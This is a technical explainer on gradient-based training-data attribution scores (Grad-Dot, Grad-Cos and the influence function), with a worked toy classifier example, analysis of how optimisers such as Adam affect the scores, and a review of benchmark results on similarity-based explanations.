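# Gradient dot products and cosine similarity as training-data attribution scores, and their relation to representer values

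## What are per-example gradients, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos?

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its importance to a given output of that model, such as a classifier's label for a photograph or a sentence written by a language model. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library for the task, lists detecting wrong labels, selecting training data and copyright compensation among the uses of attribution.

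Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, two of the simplest attribution scores, compare the gradient of the loss on a training example with the gradient of the loss on a test example. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the two gradients, and Grad-Cos takes the cosine of the angle between them.

### Leave-one-out retraining

Attribution usually starts from a counterfactual question: how would the output differ if this example had not been in the training set? The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train the model again from scratch and compare. The method is older than modern neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics. For a training example i and a test example t, the leave-one-out score is

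LOO(i, t) = (loss on t after training without i) − (loss on t after training on everything).

A positive value means the model does worse on t without i, so i helped. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such an example a proponent, and one with a negative value an opponent. Leave-one-out retraining is the usual reference for methods that need less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually justify a new method by its agreement with targets of this kind.

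Leave-one-out scoring of a training set of n examples requires training n + 1 models. This is feasible for small models, and Deng and colleagues provide 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two small classifiers, trained on a sample of 5,000 handwritten digits. But the number of models grows with the training set, and each training run takes more compute as models get larger.

Randomness in training also makes the effect of removing one example hard to measure. Two runs on identical data start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so their predictions differ somewhat, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but halving it takes about four times as many runs. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) averaged over 50 random seeds for GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They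 took 1,024 training sequences and picked 50 of them for removal. For each seed, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences, keeping the initial weights and the order of the data the same. This took 2,550 training runs to score 50 examples. Scoring all 1,024 this way would have taken 51,250 runs, and the full corpus has 232,585 blocks of text.

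*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) gives this expense as the reason researchers working on large language models also judge attribution scores by how useful they are in other tasks. Access is another problem, because someone who downloads a published model often has only its final parameters and cannot rerun the training, as Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*.

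### Loss, gradient, residual and feature vector

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Written one after another they form a long vector, θ. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example, so lower is better. The per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of one example's loss with respect to all the parameters:

g_i = ∇ℓ(example i; θ) for a training example, and g_t = ∇ℓ(example t; θ) for the test example.

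A per-example gradient has one entry per parameter. An entry of 2 means that raising this parameter by a tiny amount raises the loss on the example by about twice that amount. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves the parameters θ a small step in the opposite direction. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step, but attribution requires a separate gradient for each example, all computed at the same θ.

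For a classifier, part of the gradient has a simple form. The earlier layers turn the input into a feature vector h, the activations that enter the last linear layer. That layer multiplies h by its weight matrix W to produce the logits, one number for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's label.

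The residual r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the label is the second class, the residual is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Its entries sum to zero, and each approaches zero as the predicted probability of the labelled class approaches 1.

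The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight in row k and column j of W is r_k times h_j. So the last-layer gradient is the matrix r hᵀ, where the residual r is the model's error and the feature vector h is its representation of the input. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the two-class case, logistic regression, where the gradient is an error term times the input. Earlier linear layers follow the same pattern. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for attribution in music models, writes each layer's gradient as the product of the layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

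### The two scores

With the gradients in hand, the definitions are short:

Grad-Dot(i, t) = g_i · g_t

Grad-Cos(i, t) = (g_i · g_t) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_t‖)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Grad-Dot can take any value, whereas Grad-Cos lies between −1 and 1.

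A small training step on example i changes the loss on the test example by roughly minus the step size times g_i · g_t, so a positive score means that the step lowers the test loss and a negative score means that it raises it. Grad-Cos divides the dot product by the gradients' lengths, which are positive, so it always has the same sign as Grad-Dot, though the two scores can differ on how much an example helps or harms.

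The test gradient depends on the label used in the loss, which need not be the true label. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, use the model's predicted label because they want to find training examples that support the prediction. With the true label, the same formula measures how much a training example helps the model get the answer right. The two labels give different scores when the model misclassifies the test example.

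Deng and colleagues credit both scores to Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), but *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* defines the dot product and its normalised version for gradients of the network's *output*, not its loss. Charpiat and colleagues asked how far a parameter change meant to alter the output for one input would also alter the output for another. They deliberately left out the loss because, they argued, when labels are noisy, its derivative with respect to the output points in random directions by the end of training. Suppose a network with a single output treats two inputs identically, but the inputs have opposite labels. The measure of Charpiat and colleagues rates them as perfectly similar, while Grad-Dot on the loss gives them a negative score, because a training step towards one label is a step away from the other.

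### The influence function

The influence function estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight, and it does so by putting the inverse Hessian between the two gradients:

Influence(i, t) = g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang derive the formula by giving example i a small extra weight ε. This shifts the parameters that minimise the training loss by about −ε H⁻¹ g_i, and the test loss then shifts by about the dot product of g_t with that change. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the leave-one-out score is roughly the influence divided by n. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula, which makes helpful examples negative, while Li and colleagues write it with a positive sign. The derivation assumes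 a strictly convex loss and parameters at its minimum, and neural networks generally meet neither condition. The Hessian is also very large, with one row and one column per parameter, which for GPT2-small means about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters. Approximations greatly reduce this computation, but Li and colleagues calculate that for a single layer of GPT2-small, even with gradients compressed sixteenfold, the matrix alone would take more than 80 gigabytes. Replacing H with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, turns the influence function into Grad-Dot.

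Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos need only one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) and no Hessian or retraining. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses Grad-Cos partly because it takes less computation than scores that invert a Hessian.

### A worked example

This example uses a softmax classifier with two classes and two features, whose only parameters are the four weights in W. The first row of W minus the second is (ln 3, 0). Only this difference affects the probabilities, so the rows could be (ln 3, 0) and (0, 0). The test example has features h = (1, 0) and label 1. Its logits differ by ln 3, so the odds are three to one for class 1, and the model gives this correct label a probability of 0.75.

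The three training examples are A, B and C. A has h = (2, 1) and label 1. Its logits differ by 2 ln 3, so the odds are nine to one and the model gives its label a probability of 0.9. B has h = (1, 4) and label 1. The second feature has no effect on the probabilities at these weights, so B's label gets 0.75, the same probability as the test example's label. C has h = (1, 1) and label 2, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.25.

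Each gradient is a two-by-two table of products r_k h_j. For the test example, the residual is (−0.25, 0.25) and the table has rows (−0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0). For A, the residual is (−0.1, 0.1) and the rows are (−0.2, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.1). Grad-Dot for A is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.1. Grad-Cos is 0.1 divided by the lengths of both gradients, 0.354 and 0.316, which gives 0.894. The scores for B and C are calculated the same way.

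| Example | h | Label | Probability of label | Residual | Gradient length | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.354 | | |
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.90 | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.894 |
| B | (1, 4) | 1 | 0.75 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 1.458 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.25 | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.500 | −0.375 | −0.707 |

Both scores mark C as harmful to the test example and A and B as helpful, but they rank A and B differently. Grad-Dot scores B a quarter higher than A, while Grad-Cos gives A more than three times the score of B. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) observes that a high dot product can come from a long training gradient or from close alignment with the test gradient.

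The influence function gives another result. Suppose A, B and C are the whole training set. Written in terms of the difference between the two weight rows, the Hessian at these weights has rows (0.245, 0.3725) and (0.3725, 1.0925), and the influence scores are 0.35 for A, −0.19 for B and −1.05 for C. B, which Grad-Dot ranks as most helpful, now counts as harmful. B is large in the second feature, so upweighting B raises the second entry of the weight difference. Because both features are positive in every training example, the formula compensates by lowering the first entry, the only one the test example uses. These weights do not minimize the loss on A, B and C, so the scores illustrate the formula but are not predictions of the effect of retraining.

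Koh and Liang found the same kind of reversal in real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then dropped the inverse Hessian from the influence function. Without it, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful, because pixel values are never negative. With the inverse Hessian included, many of those images were scored as harmful.

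## What does a gradient dot product predict about one training step?

Grad-Dot approximates the change in the test loss when the model takes one small gradient step on the training example. It predicts the effect of retraining poorly because it leaves out the compensation by the other training examples, which the influence function includes.

### The first-order prediction

Take a model with parameters θ and let it make one step of plain gradient descent on example i alone, with step size η. The parameters change by −η g_i. Near θ, the test loss is roughly its current value plus the dot product of its gradient with the change in the parameters (a first-order Taylor expansion), so

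ℓ(t; θ − η g_i) ≈ ℓ(t; θ) − η g_t · g_i.

The test loss therefore falls by about η times Grad-Dot. *Stiffness* (2019), a paper on generalisation in neural networks, gives this derivation for the losses on any two data points. It treats the change in loss at one point after a step on the other as equivalent to the alignment of their gradients, and defines two measures of alignment, based on the sign of the dot product and on the cosine. Because the dot product is symmetric, a step on the test example would, to first order, lower the loss on the training example by the same amount.

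The next term of the expansion shows how far to trust the prediction:

ℓ(t; θ − η g_i) = ℓ(t; θ) − η g_t · g_i + ½ η² g_iᵀ H_t g_i + terms of order η³.

H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the test example alone, unlike the H in the influence function, which averages over the training set. The quadratic term depends on how the test loss curves in the direction of the step. If that curvature never exceeds some number L in size along the whole step, the first-order prediction is wrong by at most ½ η² L ‖g_i‖². Relative to the predicted change, the error is at most

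η L ‖g_i‖ / (2 ‖g_t‖ |Grad-Cos|).

The dot product predicts the change in test loss well when the step is small, the test loss curves little along the step, and the training gradient is not much longer than the test gradient. It is least reliable when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, because the first-order term is then close to zero and the curvature can determine whether the loss rises or falls.

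### A check on example B

We can compare the prediction with the exact result for the small linear classifier in the worked example. The gradient of B has rows (−0.25, −1) and (0.25, 1), so a step on B adds η(0.5, 2) to the difference between the two weight rows. The test example has only the first feature, so its logit difference grows from ln 3 to ln 3 + 0.5η, and its loss falls from ln(4/3), or 0.288, to ln(1 + e^(−0.5η)/3).

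| Step size η | Predicted fall, first order | Predicted fall, second order | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.244 |

At η = 0.1, the first-order prediction is within 2% of the actual fall in test loss. At η = 4, the predicted fall is 0.5, which is impossible because it exceeds the whole test loss and cross-entropy cannot go below zero. Including the quadratic term, about 0.023 η² here, improves the prediction at η = 1 but overcorrects at η = 4, where the second-order prediction is only about half the actual fall.

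Cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a linear classifier, so the quadratic term is never negative, and the first-order formula overestimates decreases in the loss and underestimates increases. For a step on C with η = 0.1, it predicts an increase of 0.0375, while the true increase is 0.0397. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the error can go either way.

### Steps on several examples at once

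A training step usually uses a batch of examples. If the step follows the sum of their gradients, the first-order change in the test loss is the sum of the changes predicted for each example, so each example's share is clear. The second-order term contains a product g_jᵀ H_t g_k for every pair of examples in the batch, and *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a paper on selecting fine-tuning data for language models, points out that the examples' effects are then no longer additive. In the worked example with η = 1, a step on A alone lowers the test loss by 0.086 and a step on B alone lowers it by 0.104. A step on both lowers it by 0.161, less than the sum of 0.190, because both examples raise the same logit difference and the loss flattens as that difference grows.

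*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) divides such joint effects using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that assigns each player its average marginal contribution over all possible groups of the other players. To first order, each example's value for one step is η times its gradient dot product. Including the second-order term also splits each pair's interaction equally between the two examples. An example's score for a whole training run is the sum of its one-step values.

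They also measured the expansion's accuracy on GPT2-small. They drew 20 random subsets from a training batch, computed the actual change in a validation loss after a plain gradient step on each subset, and compared it with the prediction. The first-order error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. With the second-order term, the errors were below 2% and 4%. The expansion should be more accurate for smaller steps, so they attribute the larger errors at the smaller learning rate to numerical error, since the relative error divides by a loss change that becomes tiny. They discarded the most extreme 20% of the errors because some subsets hardly changed the loss. The reported averages are therefore least informative about nearly perpendicular gradients, where the first-order prediction is weakest.

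### From one output to another

Charpiat and colleagues, whom researchers usually cite for both scores, work with the network's output instead of its loss. For a network f with a single output, the smallest parameter change that moves the output for an input x by a small amount ε is

δθ = ε ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

A first-order expansion at another input x′ shows that the output there moves by ε times the first of these three kernels (functions that give a similarity score to a pair of inputs):

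- Influence of x on x′: k^N(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖²
- Inner product: k^I(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)
- Correlation: k^C(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖)

The influence kernel is asymmetric. Take the difference between the small classifier's two logits as its single output. The smallest weight change that raises this output by ε for the test example also raises it by ε for B. The smallest change that raises it by ε for B raises it by only ε/17 for the test example, because B has features (1, 4) and most of the change goes into the weights on the second feature. The other two kernels are symmetric, and the correlation of the two inputs is 1/√17, or about 0.243.

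Charpiat and colleagues prove that a correlation of 1 implies equal outputs, for single-output networks that end in a linear layer or in a standard activation function applied to one. A correlation of 1 means that one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. When the last layer is linear, it adds its bias directly to the output, so the derivative of the output with respect to that bias is 1 for every input. The multiple must therefore be 1, and the gradients are equal. The derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the activations that enter it, so these activations are equal too, and so are the outputs.

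The bias matters here because in the small classifier, which has none, the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a correlation of 1 even though their logit differences are ln 3 and 2 ln 3.

Two inputs with equal gradients also have equal outputs. Charpiat and colleagues show that, in a network without shared weights, every activation that can affect the output must also be the same for both inputs. The inner product of the gradients in effect compares all the activations in the network, weighting each by its effect on the output. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across an image, so the comparison involves only weighted averages of the activations over the positions in the image.

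Many networks have several outputs, and the kernel then becomes a matrix. For d outputs, K(x′, x) has d rows and d columns, and its entry in row a and column b is the dot product of the gradient of output a at x′ with the gradient of output b at x. Moving the outputs at x by ε in a direction v moves the outputs at x′ by about

ε K(x′, x) K(x, x)⁻¹ v.

Multiplying by the inverse matrix corresponds to dividing by ‖∇f(x)‖² in the scalar case, and it also removes correlations between the outputs. A normalised version, K(x, x)^(−1/2) K(x, x′) K(x′, x′)^(−1/2), has entries between −1 and 1. Charpiat and colleagues average its diagonal to get a single similarity score.

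### Output gradients and loss gradients

None of these kernels includes a label. Charpiat and colleagues objected that label noise makes loss gradients unreliable, and they wanted a similarity measure that depends only on the network, whereas a loss gradient also depends on the training criterion.

Later citations often omit this choice. Hanawa and colleagues describe Charpiat and colleagues' proposal as measuring how much the loss falls after a small update on a training example. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* follows the original derivation but replaces the output with the loss. This gives a loss version of the asymmetric kernel, in which a step that lowers the loss on example i by ε lowers the test loss by about ε g_t · g_i / ‖g_i‖². In the worked example, the test loss falls by about ε for A and 0.059 ε for B.

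*Neural Random Projection* (Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev, 2020) uses output gradients, both for a single output and for several. It cites experiments by Hanawa and colleagues as evidence that this approach works best, although those experiments used loss gradients.

The chain rule connects the two versions. Let J_i be the Jacobian at example i, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual outputs with respect to the parameters. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so g_i = J_iᵀ r_i, with the residual r_i as the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. It follows that

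Grad-Dot(i, t) = r_iᵀ J_i J_tᵀ r_t = r_iᵀ K(x_i, x_t) r_t.

Grad-Dot is thus the output kernel K multiplied by a residual on each side. If only the last layer's weights count as parameters, K is h_i · h_t times the identity matrix, and Grad-Dot reduces to (r_i · r_t)(h_i · h_t). Hanawa and colleagues derive this factorisation for logistic regression. For B and the test example, the product is 0.125 × 1 = 0.125.

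With a single output, the residuals are plain numbers, and dividing by the gradient lengths removes their size. All that remains of them is a sign:

Grad-Cos(i, t) = sign(r_i r_t) × k^C(x_i, x_t).

In the worked example, the output correlations with the test example are 0.894 for A, 0.243 for B and 0.707 for C. Grad-Cos gives the same values for A and B, but −0.707 for C, which has the other label. With several outputs, the residuals do not cancel this way because they also determine which combination of outputs the score compares.

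The formula also shows when label noise is a problem. In regression with a squared-error loss, the residual is proportional to the prediction minus the label. Near the end of training, its sign can be almost random, so two nearly identical inputs may get a Grad-Cos near 1 or near −1 by chance. In two-class classification with cross-entropy, the sign of the residual depends only on the label, so noise can flip the score only through a wrong label. For attribution, that flip is correct, because a step on a mislabelled copy of the test example raises the test loss. Label noise is therefore a strong objection to using loss gradients to measure how similar two inputs are, but a much weaker objection to using them to measure what a training example does.

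The two approaches are also closely related in classification. Charpiat and colleagues propose using the negative log-probabilities of the classes as the outputs, so the output for the labelled class is the cross-entropy loss. Grad-Dot is then a single entry of K, in the row of one example's label and the column of the other's.

### Misaligned satellite maps

Charpiat and colleagues developed their measure to explain a surprising result. They had trained networks to align satellite photographs with maps of building outlines, using training maps that were badly aligned. After each round, they used the network to realign the training maps and then trained again. Over three rounds, the median error on hand-aligned data fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. To rule out that the improvement came entirely from a few well-aligned maps, they added noise to the labels and trained again, with about equally good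 results.

Their explanation is averaging. If the same photograph appeared many times with different random errors in its map, a network with a squared-error loss could do no better than predict the average of the labels, and most of the noise would cancel. Real photographs are merely similar, so the question becomes how many of them the network treats as nearly the same. Write ŷ_j for the prediction on example j and ỹ_j for its noisy label. At the end of training, the loss gradients sum to zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with the output gradient of example i gives

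Σ_j (ŷ_j − ỹ_j) k^I(x_j, x_i) = 0.

The average prediction in the neighbourhood of example i, weighted by the kernel values, therefore equals the average noisy label under the same weights. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the noise left in that average is the original noise times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This denoising factor is 1 for an example unlike any other and 1/√N for N identical examples.

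For the satellite maps, Charpiat and colleagues estimated a factor of 0.02, the value that 2,500 identical copies would give. The estimate varied by about 10% across inputs and training rounds. The prediction for an example can also differ from the average prediction in its neighbourhood. This difference averaged 4.4 pixels, close to the observed median error, so it seems to account for most of the remaining error.

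The calculation assumes that errors are independent with zero mean and that training has converged. Training may not have converged in the second round, where the similarities shifted upwards for all the patches the authors examined. They suspect that the average gradient was not yet zero.

The same calculation would not work with Grad-Dot. When the training gradients sum to zero, the Grad-Dot scores of all training examples for any test example also sum to zero, regardless of what the network treats as similar.

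### What the optimiser changes

The dot product predicts the result of an actual training step only if the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Computing the score also requires a test label. In the worked example, changing the test label to 2 would make the test residual (0.75, −0.75), multiply every Grad-Dot score by −3, and make C the most helpful example.

Most networks train with optimisers that modify the gradient before applying it. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average m of recent gradients. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters a little at every step. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, study Adam, which combines a running average of gradients with a separate rescaling of each parameter:

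m = β₁ m_old + (1 − β₁) g_i

v = β₂ v_old + (1 − β₂) g_i²

change in θ = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the squares, roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately. The first-order prediction is still minus the dot product of g_t with the change in θ, which gives a different formula for each optimiser:

| Optimiser | Change in θ | Predicted fall in test loss |
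|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | −η g_i | η g_t · g_i |
| With weight decay λ | −η (g_i + λθ) | η g_t · g_i + ηλ g_t · θ |
| With momentum | −η (β₁ m_old + (1 − β₁) g_i) | η (1 − β₁) g_t · g_i + ηβ₁ g_t · m_old |
| Adam | −η m / (√v + ε) | η g_t · [m / (√v + ε)] |

Weight decay adds the same term for every training example, so the ranking doesn't change, but a positive score no longer guarantees that the test loss falls. In the worked example, with λ = 0.1, the predicted fall for a step on B shrinks from 0.125 η to 0.098 η.

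Momentum also adds a shared term and spreads an example's effect over many steps. With β₁ = 0.9, a tenth of the example's gradient enters the current update and the rest enters later ones, after the parameters and the test gradient have changed.

Adam can change the ranking because it divides each entry of the update by the typical size of recent gradients for that parameter. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore count for more than they do in Grad-Dot. The effect is most extreme at the first step. Standard implementations correct for the running averages starting at zero, so the first update is almost exactly η times the sign of each gradient entry. In the worked example, the predicted effect would then be that A and B each lower the test loss by 0.5 η and C raises it by 0.5 η.

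Grad-Dot can even have the wrong sign when the model is trained with Adam. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a training gradient of (3, 1) and a test gradient of (1, −2). Grad-Dot is 1, so plain gradient descent lowers the test loss. Adam's first step uses (1, 1) in place of (3, 1), which changes the dot product to −1, so the test loss rises.

Ding and colleagues compared both predictions with the measured effect of single Adam steps on individual examples. The correlation with the measured effect was 0.84 for plain gradient dot products and 0.999 for the formula that accounts for Adam. The Adam formula's correlation stayed above 0.96 at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, while the plain dot product's was lower and varied more.

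Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values were almost uncorrelated (0.058). Wang and colleagues note that values from retraining are unstable, so noise could explain part of the disagreement, and the single-step comparison is better evidence about the formula.

A correlation of 0.84 may be enough for discarding bad data, but finding the one passage behind an output takes more precision. Wang and colleagues trained GPT2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but scored its data with plain dot products. They report that removing the examples they scored as harmful made training converge faster. Ding and colleagues gave a small language model paraphrases of training passages, then ranked about 1,000 passages by scores summed over training to find each paraphrase's source.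 The original passage's average rank was 150 with plain dot products and 6.6 with the Adam formula.

Correcting for Adam also makes the computation harder. In a linear layer, the dot product of two gradients is the product of two much shorter dot products, one between the layer's inputs and one between the loss derivatives at its outputs. Wang and colleagues use this to score a whole batch during training without storing a separate gradient for each example. Adam's division by √v prevents this factorisation, because v contains the square of the current gradient. Ding and colleagues replace the division with a linear approximation around the previous v, which restores the factorisation and keeps training at 95% of its normal speed on GPT2-small. *Filter-then-Weight* treats the optimiser's rescaling as a fixed linear operation on the gradients. LESS, which chooses fine-tuning data for language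 models, likewise uses Adam's update in place of the raw training gradient.

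## What changes when the gradients are divided by their lengths?

Dividing by the training gradient's length, unlike dividing by the test gradient's length, changes how the training examples rank for a given test example. It removes the advantage that Grad-Dot gives to examples with long gradients. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, this change made Grad-Cos much better than Grad-Dot at finding training examples that look like good evidence for a prediction. But Grad-Cos also discards the information that a gradient's length contains about wrong labels and about how far a training step moves the model.

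### The ranking for one test example

For a fixed test example, ‖g_t‖ is the same number in every score, so dividing by it rescales all the scores equally. Ranking by Grad-Cos is therefore the same as ranking by

g_t · g_i / ‖g_i‖.

If the parameters move a small distance δ in the direction of a gradient step on example i, −g_i / ‖g_i‖, the test loss falls, to first order, by δ times the quantity above. Grad-Cos therefore ranks training examples by the fall in test loss per unit of parameter movement. Grad-Dot ranks them by the fall per unit of step size, and at a given step size, an example with a longer gradient moves the parameters further.

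To first order, a step of length δ can lower the test loss by at most δ‖g_t‖, which a step on the test example itself achieves. Grad-Cos is the fraction of this maximum that a step of the same length on example i achieves.

In the worked example, a step on A lowers the test loss by 0.316 per unit of distance the weights move, which is 89% of the maximum possible rate. A step on B lowers it by 0.086 per unit, or 24% of the maximum. Grad-Dot still ranks B first because, at the same learning rate, a step on B moves the weights 4.6 times as far as a step on A.

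The loss version of the asymmetric kernel, which holds fixed how much the training example's own loss falls, divides by ‖g_i‖². If two training gradients point in the same direction, this version therefore ranks the shorter one higher, while Grad-Dot ranks the longer one higher and Grad-Cos ranks them equally. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly can then get a very large score, because lowering its loss by even a small amount requires a large change in the parameters.

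The test gradient's length starts to matter when we combine scores from several test examples. In an average of Grad-Dot over a test set, the test examples with the longest gradients dominate, and these are often the ones the model gets wrong. Grad-Cos gives each test example the same weight.

The last-layer gradient is r hᵀ, whose length is ‖r‖ ‖h‖, so it can be long because the residual r is large or because the feature vector h is. B has the same residual as the test example but a feature vector four times as long. C's gradient is about as long as B's, mostly because the model gives C's label a probability of only 0.25.

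### Three tests of similarity

Hanawa and colleagues wanted training examples that could justify a prediction to a user. For example, a model might classify a picture as a cat because it resembles training pictures of cats. They compared fourteen scores on six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10), questions (TREC), news items (AGNews), and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network. Most of the networks had between 1,000 and 27,000 parameters, and the largest, a MobileNetV2 for the photographs, had 2.2 million. They ran each test ten times, training a model on a random subset of the data, drawing 500 test examples, and scoring every training example against each of them.

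The model randomisation test measures the rank correlation between scores computed with the trained model and scores computed with random weights. Scores that hardly change cannot reflect what the model has learned, so the correlation should be close to zero.

The identical class test checks whether the top-scoring training example has the label that the model predicts for the test example. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two and trained a model to tell only these two apart. A score passes if its top training example comes from the same original class as the test example. If a merged class contains cats and frogs, for example, the top training example for a cat should be another cat. The researchers used only test examples that the model classified correctly.

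Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos both passed the randomisation test easily, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.04. The cosine of the last-layer feature vectors also counted as passing, although its correlation reached 0.60 on Segment. The table gives average success rates on the other two tests for six of the scores. Relative influence normalises the influence function, and the Fisher kernel replaces the inverse Hessian with the inverse Fisher information matrix.

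| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 |

On the class test, Grad-Cos never fell below 0.97 for any dataset or model, while Grad-Dot varied widely around its average. Grad-Dot reached 1.00 with logistic regression on photographs, questions and news, but only 0.30 with the network for digits and 0.26 with MobileNetV2. Hanawa and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which all ten top-scoring examples must have the predicted label. Grad-Cos passed this at least 84% of the time for every model, while Grad-Dot's rate was zero for the digit network and for MobileNetV2.

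The subclass results are less clear-cut. Grad-Cos succeeded 98% of the time with logistic regression on digits but only 39% of the time with logistic regression on photographs. The closest alternative was the cosine of the activations in all hidden layers together, which averaged 0.738. It did better than Grad-Cos for both networks trained on photographs (0.71 against 0.54 for MobileNetV2, and 0.50 against 0.43 for the smaller network). Hanawa and colleagues rejected it because it failed the randomisation test, with correlations of almost 0.8 on digits and on Segment. Some of the low scores may also be due to the models, since plots of the hidden activations showed fairly clear subclass clusters for digits and questions but only vague ones for photographs and news.

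One of their news headlines shows how the scores differ. The test headline reports that the presidential candidate John Kerry had widened his lead in a California poll. Grad-Cos selected a headline about a poll in which George W. Bush led Kerry, Grad-Dot selected one about the adjournment of a trial, and the influence function selected one about the death of a Greek judoka.

### Why long gradients win

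Hanawa and colleagues trace the poor results of Grad-Dot, the influence function and the Fisher kernel to gradient length. Each of these scores is a dot product φ_t · φ_i, where φ is the gradient itself for Grad-Dot and the gradient multiplied by H^(−1/2) for the influence function. An unsuitable training example j outscores a suitable example i whenever

‖φ_i‖ < ‖φ_j‖ cos(φ_t, φ_j).

Multiplying both sides by ‖φ_t‖ shows why. The left side becomes the highest score i could get with perfect alignment, and the right side becomes j's actual score. If φ_j is ten times as long as φ_i, j outscores i whenever the cosine between φ_j and φ_t is above 0.1, however well i matches the test example.

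A and B satisfy this condition. B's gradient length times its cosine is 1.458 × 0.243 = 0.354, which is more than A's gradient length of 0.316, so B would outrank A under Grad-Dot even if A's gradient pointed in the same direction as the test gradient.

This explanation was checked on the smaller network for photographs. Very few training images had extremely long vectors, but every image that the three dot-product scores selected did. The same few images ranked highest for many different test images, regardless of class.

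If length is the problem, normalising should fix it. Hanawa and colleagues tried replacing the dot product with either a cosine or a Euclidean distance. These changes worked best for the Fisher kernel. With a cosine, its average success rate rose from 0.23 to about 0.96 on the class test and from 0.18 to about 0.71 on the subclass test. Using a cosine also turns Grad-Dot into Grad-Cos and the influence function into relative influence.

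But gradient length does not explain every failure. On photographs, relative influence still found the right class only 12% of the time with the smaller network and 13% with logistic regression, compared with about 10% for random choice among ten classes. The cause may be the estimate of the inverse Hessian.

### Residuals and inputs

To explain why Grad-Cos does so well on the class test, Hanawa and colleagues normalise the factorised dot product for linear classifiers, (r_i · r_t)(x_i · x_t), where the input x takes the place of the feature vector. Dividing it by the gradients' lengths, ‖r_i‖ ‖x_i‖ and ‖r_t‖ ‖x_t‖, gives

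Grad-Cos(i, t) = cos(r_i, r_t) × cos(x_i, x_t).

The first factor compares the model's errors on the two examples, and the second compares the inputs.

The residual factor depends heavily on the labels. A residual is negative or zero at the example's own label and positive or zero everywhere else. If two examples have the same label, every product of matching entries is therefore at least zero, and so is the cosine. If the labels differ, the products at those two labels are negative. If the model spreads its error evenly over the wrong classes, the residual cosine is 1 for two examples with the same label and −1/(C − 1) for two with different labels, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the cosine for different labels is about −0.11.

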